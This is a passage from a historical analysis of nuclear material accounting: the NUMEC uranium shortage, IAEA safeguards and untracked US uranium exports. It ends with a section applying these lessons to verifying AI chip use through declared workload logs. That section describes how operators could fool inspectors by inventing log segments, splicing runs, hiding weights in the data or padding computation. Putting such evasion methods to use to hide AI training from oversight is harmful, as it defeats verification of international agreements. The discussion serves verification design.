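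NUMEC then had to settle the contract by the end of April 1965. It told the AEC that it could not, and proposed moving the remaining uranium to another agreement, which would have delayed the final accounting until it had processed the scrap. The AEC agreed on condition that a physical inventory was taken first and that NUMEC paid for any losses. The inventory showed that about 53 kilograms of U-235 were missing, while NUMEC had declared losses of about 33 kilograms. The company rejected the AEC's figure because the count left out enriched uranium in waste such as used filters.

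While the contract was open, NUMEC could treat a shortage as scrap it had not yet recovered. The AEC learned how much was missing only because a payment came due.

In November 1965 the AEC sent a headquarters team to work out the plant's total loss since it opened.

| Quantity, to 31 October 1965 | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Total loss, as the AEC calculated it | 178 |
| Total loss that NUMEC had reported | 149 |
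| Part of the AEC's total that left by known routes | 84.2 |
| Part with no known route (MUF) | 93.8 |
| Part of the AEC's total that it ascribed to the Westinghouse contract | 61 |

The team used records and existing data to account for most of the material lost through known routes, such as chimneys and sewers, but it also used estimates and judgement. The 93.8 kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF) would have been enough for roughly three to five explosive devices, by the GAO's figures.

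NUMEC had buried contaminated waste in 1961, 1962 and 1963, apparently believing that it contained very little uranium. In the autumn of 1965 the company dug up two of the pits while AEC staff watched, and it eventually recovered about 7.4 kilograms of U-235. The company had underestimated the uranium in its waste, but not by nearly enough to explain the shortage.

### Missing and unreliable records

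AEC staff had criticised NUMEC's accounts since their first survey in September 1960, when they recommended separate records for each part of the plant. The following May they said the company met the AEC's requirements. In 1962 a headquarters team found incomplete ledgers, a backlog of scrap that nobody could readily match to a contract, and a 14-month gap between physical inventories. After two AEC representatives visited for a day in February 1963, their office called the company's performance "very commendable". A year later the AEC again found the controls inadequate.

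The early 1964 survey also found more uranium than NUMEC was responsible for under some of its scrap contracts. The company was mixing uranium from contracts that prohibited mixing and kept an internal account that it left out of its reports to the AEC. A surplus on one contract can conceal a shortage on another, so the AEC could not rely on any single contract's balance.

The GAO could not trace the Westinghouse uranium from one material balance area of the plant to the next. Foremen kept the slips that recorded each transfer, and some were lost before anyone copied them into the ledger. NUMEC had counted its stock for the plant as a whole, so it could not compare each area's ledger with the stock actually there. The burial records did not show how much uranium was in the waste.

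The AEC's team had asked for production records, which might have shown how much material each step normally lost and when and where the uranium disappeared. NUMEC could not link batches to dates or put them in order. Supervisors had also destroyed many of the records during a clean-up at the time of a strike in January and February 1964. The AEC called the destruction inadvertent, and the GAO repeated that description.

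The GAO blamed both NUMEC and the AEC. It thought NUMEC should have realised that its system did not work, and that the AEC had relied on suggestions when it could have imposed requirements or stationed an inspector at the plant. The AEC had also judged NUMEC by standards written for government-owned plants without clearly telling the company what those standards were.

In January 1967 the AEC approved rules that made firms with more than a minimum amount of material write down their accounting procedures, submit them for review and take an inventory at least once a year. These rules would have helped investigators narrow down a later loss, but they could not restore the missing history at Apollo.

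By the end of 1966 NUMEC had reported losses of about 260 kilograms since the plant opened. It attributed nearly all the increase since October 1965 to the large quantities it had processed. Its books showed 21,750 kilograms of U-235 received, 19,865 shipped and 1,625 in stock. These figures balance exactly once the 260 is included, but they had to, because the reported losses included whatever the inventories failed to find. The stock figure was also unreliable, because the AEC had refused to accept the September 1966 inventory, which left out about 590 filters and other items, and about half of the plant's uranium was still in scrap in the spring of 1967.

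### A payment of about $929,000

In November 1965 NUMEC agreed to pay about $1.13 million within a year for the 94 kilograms of U-235 it still owed on the Westinghouse contract. The debt was close in size to the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) only by coincidence, since it included scrap that NUMEC later recovered. Over the year NUMEC returned material worth about $301,000 but never returned 67 kilograms of the U-235. It paid about $834,000 for what it did not return, or about $929,000 in cash including use charges and interest.

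| Westinghouse contract, to November 1966 | All uranium (kg) | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Received by NUMEC | 1,086.9 | 1,012.5 |
| Delivered as product | 765.1 | 712.5 |
| Owed as scrap | 321.9 | 300.0 |
| Returned as scrap | 390.6 | 232.9 |
| Difference | 68.8 too much | 67.0 too little |

NUMEC returned more uranium than it owed but was still 67 kilograms short of U-235. The uranium it had received was about 93 per cent U-235, but the last 160 kilograms it returned were only about 16 per cent, so some of the returned uranium must have come from other work. A loss on one contract could therefore appear in another contract's account, and the missing 67 kilograms may not have been lost from the rocket fuel.

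The GAO concluded that the settlement reasonably protected the government's financial interest. But the settlement did not explain the loss, and the company would have owed the same amount whether it had lost the uranium down its drains or sold it.

### The case for loss in processing

In December 1965, when about 55 kilograms were unaccounted for on the Westinghouse contract, NUMEC gave the AEC its explanation in a letter, which the GAO printed. The company had never made this product before and never made it again. The work involved crushing, melting and coating fine particles, and much of the material went through the process more than once. NUMEC thought it could have lost up to 30 kilograms this way, or 3 per cent of what it had received.

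NUMEC traced most of the rest to its scrap recovery line, where it processed scrap from different contracts one after another without fully cleaning out the line in between. It divided the recovered uranium among the contracts in proportion to what each had put in, and generally assumed a loss of 1.5 per cent. When it later kept two large contracts separate, it found losses of 4.1 and 3.0 per cent. At 3.5 per cent, the 1,020 kilograms of U-235 in its earlier scrap contracts would have lost about 36 kilograms, but NUMEC had declared about 15. The company suggested that it had unknowingly made up the 21-kilogram difference with Westinghouse uranium.

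The two estimates together cover about 51 of the 55 kilograms, and the GAO's figures for the returned scrap support the claim that NUMEC mixed its contracts. The estimates themselves are weaker. The 3.5 per cent figure comes from only two jobs, one of which had not yet closed. It also measures all the uranium that did not come out of the line, so theft of scrap would have raised it too. Even if NUMEC was right about which contract should bear the loss, it still had to show how the uranium left the plant.

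The AEC put the total loss at about 1.2 per cent of everything the plant had received, which was higher than at other commercial plants doing roughly comparable work, but not by an unexpected amount. The 93.8 kilograms of MUF was about 0.6 per cent of receipts. If NUMEC's measurements of incoming uranium had been 0.6 per cent too high on average and its other measurements had been right, the books would have shown this MUF with nothing missing. But shipper and receiver had to agree on the figures for each transfer, which would have made a large bias harder to miss.

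The AEC's team found no evidence of diversion but could not say with certainty that there had been none. The GAO also found no evidence and saw no reason to question the AEC's conclusion.

### The case for theft

Gilinsky thinks it is beyond a reasonable doubt that Israel took the uranium. Roger Mattson, who has written a book on the affair and worked with him on it, is more cautious. He writes in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, that the evidence for a diversion is strong but not incontrovertible.

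Israel had a motive to obtain uranium, because in the early to mid-1960s it did not yet have plutonium from its reactor at Dimona. NUMEC had a joint venture with Israeli partners to irradiate food and sent large shipments to Israel. The AEC did not track the nuclear material that firms exported, relying instead on the firms' own records. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, often met Israeli officials, including scientific attachés who Gilinsky believes were intelligence agents. Prosecutors never charged Shapiro, and his contacts alone do not show that any uranium left the plant.

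Gilinsky also argues from the plant's loss rates. Losses of highly enriched uranium came to more than 2 per cent of throughput in the ten years to 1968, mostly under NUMEC's original management, and to less than 0.2 per cent in the ten years after that. The fall could reflect an end to theft, but it could also reflect better housekeeping and a different mix of work. By 1967 the GAO was reporting real improvements in NUMEC's accounts.

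The timing of the loss is also ambiguous. Gilinsky points out that an AEC inventory showed more uranium missing from 1963 than from any other year, and that in December 1963 NUMEC delivered a 600-pound package to the Israeli airline El Al, listed as neutron sources. But NUMEC did much of the initial conversion for the Westinghouse contract between October 1962 and October 1963, so processing losses were probably high that year too. The GAO also concluded that the records were too poor to show even roughly when the MUF arose.

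In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers at the plant's loading dock one night in early 1965. He said they were loading what looked like containers of highly enriched uranium, and that the shipping papers named a vessel bound for Israel. He gave this statement 15 years after the night he described, and the plant's later owner had dismissed him in 1978. Gilinsky himself says such accounts are difficult to assess now.

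In September 1968 four Israelis visited Apollo, and three of them gave false descriptions of their jobs. One, Rafael Eitan, was a senior agent of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. The visit is good evidence that Israeli intelligence was interested in the plant, but it came more than three years after the AEC discovered the shortage.

The strongest evidence of theft would come from samples that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reportedly took in Israel in about 1968. Officials who heard the CIA's briefings said that the samples contained highly enriched uranium from the American enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Mattson explains that only Portsmouth produced uranium enriched to 97.7 per cent, that it was used only in fuel for the US Navy, and that NUMEC processed some of it. If the samples were at that level, they would suggest a loss from Apollo's naval work rather than from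 the rocket contract, which used uranium at about 93 per cent, although NUMEC's mixing could have moved a loss from one contract to the other. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that officials had acknowledged no meaningful link between the samples and the plant's uranium, which Mattson disputes. The CIA's analysis is still secret, so outsiders cannot check the enrichment figure.

### Why the books could not decide

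In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the agency's accounts might not reveal this kind of theft. According to the minutes in Mattson's collection, the staff said a shipper working with a foreign government could in theory send more material abroad than the company's records showed. The accounting system relied on firms being honest and financially responsible. The staff recommended telling Congress that the AEC had no evidence or suspicion of diversion but could not rule it out.

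Uranium stuck in a duct and uranium secretly shipped abroad have the same effect on material unaccounted for (MUF). Investigators can tell them apart only with other information, such as a measurement of the duct or a record of what passed through the gate. At Apollo the internal records were incomplete, and the company itself had written the export records.

The estimate of known losses was uncertain too. Gilinsky argues that both NUMEC and the AEC wanted a small unexplained figure and so made generous allowances for waste. If so, more than 93.8 kilograms could have been stolen. But NUMEC also did not fully report what went up its chimneys and down its drains, which would have made the unexplained figure too large. The GAO could not correct for either error.

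Dismantling the plant did not settle the question. After 1978 its later owner, Babcock & Wilcox, recovered 95 kilograms of U-235 from equipment and structures and estimated that another 31 remained in the concrete. Gilinsky objects that this recovery cannot explain the earlier shortage, because the plant's cumulative MUF had reached 463 kilograms by then. Subtracting the 126 kilograms still leaves 337. Some of the recovered uranium may also have been in the accounts already, as a normal loss. His objection is sound. But the recovery also shows that the building could hold about as much U-235 as had gone missing by 1965, although nobody knows how much it held that year.

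The totals vary. Gilinsky's 2013 article also cites government figures of 269 kilograms lost up to 1968 and 76 unaccounted for from 1969 to 1978. These add up to 345, close to the 337 that remained after the plant's dismantling but well short of 463, a difference he does not explain. *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) gives the unexplained loss by 1968 as more than 330 kilograms. Estimates of how many bombs the missing uranium could have made therefore depend heavily on which total the writer uses.

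The official finding of no evidence also depended on how hard anyone had looked. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi told President Ford that the FBI had never investigated the missing uranium, because the AEC had advised it that poor accounting was the likely cause. Levi ordered an investigation, 11 years after the inventory that revealed the shortage. In 1977 a White House aide described the CIA's case as "persuasive, though not conclusive". Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that the evidence pointed both ways and that a judgement would have to rest on instinct. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, a secret 1978 GAO review did not settle the question either.

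If Israel did take the uranium, its account under the bilateral agreement could still have balanced, because the account covered only what the United States had supplied for Israel's research reactor. Inspectors at Nahal Soreq could have counted every fuel element correctly without detecting uranium smuggled out of Apollo, Pennsylvania.

A discrepancy gave the AEC a reason to investigate but seldom showed what had happened to the material. Investigators could settle a case when they found the material, as at Hanford, or the accounting error, as at Argonne. Otherwise they had to rely on witnesses, intelligence and their own judgement. A foreign government that wanted to keep its secrets could have denied them most of that evidence.

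### The national totals of 1977 and 1978

Apollo was one plant among many with unexplained differences. The AEC had set limits for private plants in 1973, and in July 1976 the GAO recommended that the government set numerical criteria for when a MUF becomes significant at its own nuclear facilities. In May 1977, GAO's *An Unclassified Digest of a Classified Report* listed measurement limits and delays in accounting for missing material among the system's weaknesses. It also suggested that the NRC monitor each material balance area as well as the plant as a whole, as the AEC had urged NUMEC to do in 1960.

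Congress was pressing the government to publish its figures. In August 1977 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's own plants, and the NRC each published a report on inventory differences. According to Gilinsky and Mattson, the White House feared that the figures would revive the Apollo story. Brzezinski wrote to Carter that month about the difficulty of keeping attention on ERDA's technical explanations and away from the CIA's information.

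That summer Lee Gossick, a senior NRC official, told a congressional hearing that his agency had no evidence of the theft of a significant amount of nuclear material. His answer, quoted in *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive*, left open the possibility of small thefts. The CIA had told a small group at the NRC in 1976 that it believed the Apollo uranium was in Israel, and Gossick's answer led to an inquiry into his testimony.

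The published figures differed from those the agencies had earlier given the GAO and Congress. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (May 1978) traced most of the changes to the Department of Energy, which had by then replaced ERDA. The department had removed entries that were not really MUF and separated low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Another large change concerned the Portsmouth enrichment plant. These corrections were legitimate, but the department had previously been unable to separate the two kinds of uranium in its contractors' data, so the totals could not show how much bomb material was missing. The GAO called this inability a serious past weakness.

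The GAO said the changes raised questions about the reliability of the data and showed how imprecise the accounting was. The government has continued to revise its figures. According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, the cumulative inventory difference for American plutonium was 2.8 tonnes in a 1996 report and 2.4 tonnes in a later one.

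## Did the accounts hold up in later decades?

A country's account with the United States could balance while the country made plutonium in a reactor the account did not cover. This happened in Israel and India, whose 1974 nuclear explosion led Congress to tighten the terms of supply. By then the IAEA was taking over the inspections, and American agencies later found they could not say where much of the exported uranium was.

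### Reactors that the accounts did not cover

Israel built a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. The 1955 agreement did not cover the reactor because it ran on natural uranium that the United States had not supplied. Israel therefore owed the AEC no reports on it, and its reports on the reactor at Nahal Soreq could be accurate without mentioning Dimona.

Dimona was far more important for a weapons programme than Soreq, which ran on highly enriched fuel and would make almost no plutonium. In December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that Dimona would produce 24 megawatts of heat. At the 0.7 to 0.8 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day that the IAEA's example implied, it would make 5 to 6 kilograms in a year with 300 full-power days, roughly enough for one explosive device.

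American scientists visited Dimona about once a year for most of the 1960s. The visits were based on an understanding between American and Israeli leaders, so the scientists lacked safeguards inspectors' rights to audit records and account for material. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the site, told a British newspaper about an underground plutonium separation plant that the American visitors had not found.

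In India's case, the United States did supply material. It provided the heavy water for CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor supplied by Canada. The 1956 heavy water contract included a promise of peaceful use but did not require reports on the reactor or allow the AEC to inspect it. The 1963 agreement covered the Tarapur power station, so India could report fully on Tarapur while CIRUS made plutonium outside any American account.

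A careful account of the heavy water would not have shown what happened to the plutonium. Heavy water stays in the reactor, apart from small losses through leaks and evaporation, so an inspector could have found every tonne in place while 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year formed in the fuel, which was not American. The United States would have needed the rule of pursuit from the AEC's comprehensive agreements to follow that plutonium, and the 1956 contract did not include that rule.

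The two governments also disagreed about what the promise of peaceful use meant, and better accounts could not have settled this. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, although the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept any nuclear explosive as a peaceful use.

Congress addressed these weaknesses in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the amended Atomic Energy Act, a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, whatever its origin, to keep receiving American supplies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) lists the other required terms. Safeguards on supplied material must continue after an agreement ends, which closes the kind of gap that worried Congress in Israel's case in 1965. The United States can also demand its material back if such a country explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards,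 though by 2011 it had never used this right.

The new terms took effect slowly because they depended on new agreements. According to GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), virtually all exports of highly enriched uranium (20 per cent U-235 or more) were still going out under agreements the government had not renegotiated.

### The IAEA takes over

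The United States wanted an international inspectorate partly so that competing suppliers would not each run their own safeguards in the same countries, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Current Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Exports* (2014). In September 1963 Japan, the United States and the IAEA agreed that the IAEA would apply safeguards to what the United States had supplied to Japan. By April 1965 there were twelve such agreements. The promises of peaceful use and the limits on supply stayed in force, but the AEC suspended its own inspections.

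The United States also placed a few of its own reactors, including Yankee, under IAEA safeguards, and had to keep records and send reports on those reactors as any other country would. This arrangement gave the inspectors practice at a large power reactor and made it easier for the United States to ask other governments to accept inspection. It was a weak test of whether the accounts could catch cheating, because the United States already made plutonium for weapons elsewhere and had no reason to divert Yankee's.

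The IAEA replaced its 1961 rules in 1965. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, and in 1972 the IAEA published a model for the agreements that the treaty required countries to conclude.

| Subject | 1961 | 1965 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat, small research facilities and their material | Reactors of any size, with reprocessing plants added in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities |
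| Keeping of records | At least two years | At least two years | At least five years |
| Regular reports | Normally twice a year | Separate accounting and operating reports | Changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, and a material balance within 30 days of a physical inventory |

The 1965 rules also gave a clearer test for an unusual loss. A country had to report without delay if it had good reason to believe that missing material exceeded the normal losses the IAEA had accepted for that plant. The 1972 model went further and called for the country and the IAEA to set limits on losses in advance. Each country also had to run a national accounting system.

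Under the 1972 model, the IAEA's formal conclusion for each material balance area is the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy of that figure. Keeping records longer made it more likely that a reactor's power log would still exist when its fuel was reprocessed.

In a country that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, the new system would have covered reactors like Dimona and CIRUS, whoever had built them. But Israel and India did not join, and the IAEA applied safeguards there only to particular items, which did not include Dimona or CIRUS.

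The wider coverage also made it harder for suppliers to track their own exports. The IAEA now had to account for all the nuclear material in a country, so it did not need to know which uranium was American. According to GAO, IAEA inspectors do not verify material by country of origin, and the agency keeps countries' inventory figures confidential unless the parties agree to share them. The IAEA can still notice a discrepancy between two countries' shipping records. But according to the NRC, the United States stopped applying bilateral safeguards after the NPT. It therefore lost a regular way to compare its exports with what recipients still held.

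The IAEA also had too few inspectors. In 1981 it carried out only about half of the routine inspection effort it considered necessary, GAO reported the following year. It did not visit some research reactors at all in a typical year, including a few with enough fresh highly enriched uranium for a bomb. IAEA officials said their inspectors measured the quantity of only about 10 per cent of the material under safeguards. They could not measure fuel inside reactors, and they lacked suitable instruments for much of the rest.

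In 1979 the IAEA's detection goal for highly enriched uranium was 25 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. That was 125 times the 200 grams on which it had based its 1961 inspection timetable, although the 200 grams was a permitted uncertainty, not a detection goal. The goal did little to protect small stocks because the IAEA automatically considered it met wherever the reported stock was below 25 kilograms. A country could therefore have collected smaller amounts from several reactors.

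For larger stocks, the problem was timing. The IAEA estimated that a country could turn pure, unirradiated highly enriched uranium into bomb material in 7 to 10 days, or used fuel in one to three months. An annual inspection could confirm that the uranium was there on the day of the visit, but it would usually come far too late to detect a diversion before the country finished a bomb.

### The search for exported uranium

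GAO found in 1982 that the Department of Energy's central computer system for tracking highly enriched uranium abroad was incomplete and inaccurate. The department had not checked the quantities against some of its own readily available data. Officials considered the system unreliable. The department and the NRC had three other systems that collected information on the same material, and GAO recommended combining the systems and checking the entries against other records.

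Ten years later, in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 (reproduced in part by Argonne National Laboratory), Congress gave the NRC 90 days to report the location and status of highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported. The NRC reported in January 1993 that it could not reconcile American records with those of all the foreign holders in that time. It said a thorough reconciliation could take several more months, if Euratom agreed to take part.

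The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later examined the papers behind the 1993 report. The NRC had estimated each partner's holdings from American records and asked the partners for their own figures. The figures agreed in 22 cases and disagreed in 6, and in 8 cases the partner did not answer in time. The NRC had verified the location of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or less than 7 per cent.

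The matches therefore covered very little of the uranium, even though they made up most of the cases. If the 1,160 kilograms are the total for the 22 matches, the matching partners held about 50 kilograms each on average, and partners that disagreed or did not answer held nearly all the rest. A match also showed only that two sets of books agreed, because the NRC did not take a new physical inventory for the exercise. The 1993 report promised more work on the mismatches, but GAO found no later report on them.

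GAO's summary describes the 17,500 kilograms as the total exported, but its main text describes them as the amount remaining overseas in January 1993. The second description fits later evidence better, because the NRC has since counted about 22,600 kilograms exported for research and test reactors alone, nearly all of it before 1990.

### Why the United States could not say where it was

The American accounts held up for exports but not for what happened to the material abroad. The main database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, holds data on exports since 1950, and GAO considered it reliable for tracking them. It also contains some transfers between foreign countries. But it does not record what foreign reactors burned, what plutonium they produced, or what reprocessing plants recovered, so nobody could use it to calculate a current inventory of the material abroad.

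In the 1960s, recipients sent the AEC material balance reports that covered these changes. By 2011, most agreements required a partner to report its inventory only if the United States asked, and American agencies did not ask systematically. They compared totals every year with five partners, only one of which gave figures for each facility. Japan's annual report was 69 pages long, while Euratom's covered 27 countries in one page.

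GAO asked several offices for a current list of American material abroad, by country and facility, but did not receive one. Database staff thought the programme for returning uranium to the United States had good data on locations, but the programme said it was not responsible for keeping an inventory. A long-serving contractor at the Department of Energy had tried to compile a list but could not reconcile the sources.

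Australia, also a supplier, does more. It compares inventories with each of its partners every year and reports to its parliament on where its nuclear material is and what has happened to it. American officials argued that doing the same would be a heavy burden because agreements are reciprocal. If the United States exchanged facility-level figures with Australia, Australia would have to report on a few sites and the United States on hundreds.

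The Departments of Energy and State and the NRC rejected GAO's proposal for annual comparisons with every partner as impractical, unnecessary and costly, though they had not analysed what it would cost. They pointed to the IAEA's safeguards. Relying on those safeguards is reasonable if the only aim is to detect diversion by a country whose material is all under them. But the United States also has the right to approve transfers of its material to third countries and its reprocessing. As GAO pointed out, the United States can hardly tell whether partners are asking for approval when it does not know what they hold.

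### The balance of 2014

In June 2013 the Department of Energy produced an inventory showing that more than 13,000 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium remained abroad, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015). In January 2014 the NRC published a fuller history of the uranium that the United States had exported as fuel for research and test reactors, or as targets, which reactors irradiate to make medical isotopes. *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (Horn and Emche, 2015) reports that NRC staff reviewed nearly 1,700 export transactions and 1,400 imports, and compared them with nearly 800 export licences and amendments.

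The NRC's figures form a rough material balance for all such exports since 1957.

| Highly enriched uranium for research and test reactors | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Exported | 22,600 |
| Returned to the United States | 7,700 |
| Still abroad, in 20 countries | 6,100 |
| Diluted to below 20 per cent enrichment | 4,300 |
| Burned in reactors | 2,400 |
| In highly diluted waste | 500 |
| Not reconciled | 1,600 |

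The unreconciled 1,600 kilograms are about 7 per cent of the exports and would be enough for about 50 to 80 nuclear devices, based on GAO's figures for one device. The amount resembles "material unaccounted for", but the NRC could not give it a limit of error. Several other entries are estimates, and the count of material still abroad comes from records.

The 2,400 kilograms burned in reactors is a minimum, equal to about 11 per cent of exports. If reactors had burned 18 per cent, the gap would disappear. The NRC could not test this explanation because foreign operators did not have to report burn-up to the United States. Burn-up had been one of the few things recipients had to report under the early agreements.

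The Department of Energy's figure of 13,000 kilograms of uranium still abroad is consistent with the NRC's figure of 6,100 kilograms. The Department counted uranium for all civilian uses, including the significant quantities exported for experimental power reactors, while the NRC counted only uranium for research and test reactors.

The historical totals are harder to reconcile. In 1982 GAO put exports for research and test reactors since 1954 at more than 16,000 kilograms. The NRC's figures imply that about 21,500 kilograms had left by 1990. If both are right, the United States exported up to 5,500 kilograms in about eight years, even though exports had fallen sharply since their peak in the late 1960s. The tracking system used in 1982 may have missed some shipments, as GAO's criticism of it suggests, or the two agencies may have defined research fuel differently.

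One reason the NRC gave for its gaps was that American records usually show only the country to which a shipment first went. For example, a French plant might receive American uranium and make fuel for a reactor in another Euratom country. The used fuel could then return to France for reprocessing, and the recovered uranium could go into fuel for a reactor somewhere else. American records might still show one delivery to France, because Euratom had no legal duty to report the later moves.

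Processing made the uranium's history harder to follow. Each step in making fuel left some uranium in waste, often at plants that no longer exist. French and British plants sometimes reprocessed highly enriched fuel together with less enriched fuel, which produced uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. Plants also mixed American uranium with uranium from Britain, France or Russia, after which no measurement could reliably distinguish the American share. Secrecy laws prevented some countries from sharing the size and location of their stocks.

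Some of the missing records were the government's own. The NRC found 13 requests to use American uranium for something other than its original purpose, but no record of whether the government had approved them or whether the recipients had gone ahead. More recent exports are much better documented, because licence applications since the 1980s have included increasingly detailed information on stocks, needs and waste.

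### A gap in the records or a diversion?

The NRC reported no evidence, and no reason to believe, that anyone had stolen American highly enriched uranium from a foreign facility or diverted it. One of its reasons was that no country had ever notified the United States of a loss. That is weak evidence against diversion, because a government that had diverted uranium would have no reason to report it. The NRC also cited the IAEA's inspections, which are better evidence, at least for countries where they cover all nuclear material, despite the shortage of inspectors.

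The location of most of the uranium also makes diversion less likely. In 2011 American officials told GAO that they believed over 10,000 kilograms were in fuel from reactors in Germany, France and Japan. France has its own nuclear weapons and would gain little by diverting American uranium, and Germany and Japan have accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The officials had a general idea of where the uranium was, though their colleagues could not match it to an inventory for each facility.

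The public record supports few conclusions about individual countries, because the NRC put the details in a non-public annex to its report. The public part lists Iran, Israel and Pakistan among the countries that still held at least 1 kilogram of American highly enriched uranium. All three once had cooperation agreements with the United States, but none of these agreements was in force by 2011. Iran had received only 5.2 kilograms, according to GAO's 1982 report, far less than a bomb requires. The public figures don't show whether the gap includes a few kilograms from a country of concern, because the 1,600 kilograms are a total for all recipients.

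Theft by outsiders is a separate risk. American teams made 55 visits to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010 to assess their guards, fences and alarms. They found that the sites met IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other 7 are unknown. The Department of Energy argued that the best measure of success was that no American material had been stolen since the 1970s, when someone took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. GAO replied that reported thefts are a poor measure without a good inventory, since a site might not notice that something is gone.

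In 2015 GAO identified 11 important sites that American teams had not visited for over 20 years. The sites held more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy had told GAO that it finished its work on such visits in September 2014, as far as access allowed. Some countries had refused entry to their sites.

When GAO followed up on its 2011 recommendations, it counted the 2013 uranium inventory as a success and closed the recommendation for it. But by September 2016 the agencies had not set up a central database for American material abroad or extended reporting by facility to other partners.

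Plutonium had received less attention, although the amounts are larger. In 1995 the government expected that over the next 10 to 20 years European and Japanese plants would separate 250 tons of plutonium subject to American rights. Most of it would come from used power-reactor fuel, so no American export record would show its weight. GAO concluded in 2011 that the United States would not be able to identify the European countries or facilities that held it. In 2013 the Department of Energy planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016. In June 2017 its officials told GAO that they had begun to reconcile the American-controlled plutonium abroad and would need several more years.

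## Can the use of AI chips be accounted for from declared logs?

The United States lost track of much of its exported uranium partly because recipients stopped reporting what their reactors had burned or produced. Proposals for checking AI development depend on the same kind of report. The operator of a set of AI chips would keep and declare a usage log of which workloads ran, when, and how much computation they used. An outside inspector would then check whether the declared workloads account for what the chips did or could have done. Researchers call this check compute accounting.

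The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding two numbers. Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and training a large model takes an enormous number of FLOP. Running the finished model to answer users, called inference, takes far fewer per answer, but the total over many answers can be large.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such accounts for an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops the method in more detail and for more kinds of rule. It covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checks on smaller users would be more intrusive and need greater precision. Both works are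 designs, and much of the technology they require does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's practice of checking that a country's declarations are correct and complete. Operators would declare which large groups of chips they own and what those chips did. Compute accounting is meant to show that the declared chips did no other large-scale work. It works only if the declared workloads really ran, so the inspector has to check that first.

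### Re-running part of the log

During training, an operator regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The log would include the checkpoints, the training data, the code and the settings. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. For inference, the inspector regenerates a random sample of the model's answers.

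Suppose the log divides a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 segments, and the inspector re-runs 20 of them. That takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 500 chips could do in about nine days at half their full speed. If the operator invented 100 of the segments, the inspector has an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one. If the operator invented only 10, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The AEC's inspectors had the same problem when they scanned only a few of the fuel elements in a store. However, an operator gains little by inventing 1 per cent of a run.

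Re-running honestly declared work may not reproduce the logged results exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary from run to run. The inspector therefore needs a tolerance, much as a nuclear accountant needs a limit of error. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove this variation from inference with little overhead, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, they cite limited experiments in which the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

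A match is also weaker evidence than it seems. An operator could join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would fail, and 20 random checks would have a 2 per cent chance of including it. Running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights, would be more likely to find the join. An operator could also submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues list tests against these tricks but accept that new tricks might go undetected.

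Compute accounting is especially vulnerable to an operator who overstates the computation in a real workload. He could declare nearly the same run twice, or run more efficient code and give the inspector a version with pointless calculations added. A re-run would still give the right result, but the log would account for more chip time than the work had used. A fuel plant could hide a removal of material in much the same way by overstating its losses. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicate runs and unused calculations, and consider the latter harder to catch.

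### Adding up the computation

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The log lists workloads that total 40 per cent of this, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspector's re-runs support that figure. That leaves about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained.

Suppose also that an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The unexplained amount passes that threshold in the seventh month and reaches 1.9 × 10²⁶ after twelve months. Unexplained computing from different months could go into a single run, because an operator can save a half-trained model and continue training it later.

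The calculation resembles a nuclear material balance, except for one missing entry.

| Nuclear material | AI chips | Invented month (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory plus receipts | The most the chips could have done | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Shipments | Declared workloads that the inspector accepts | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Measured losses | Idle time and repeated operations that the inspector accepts | None so far |
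| Closing inventory | No equivalent | None |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | Unexplained computation | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

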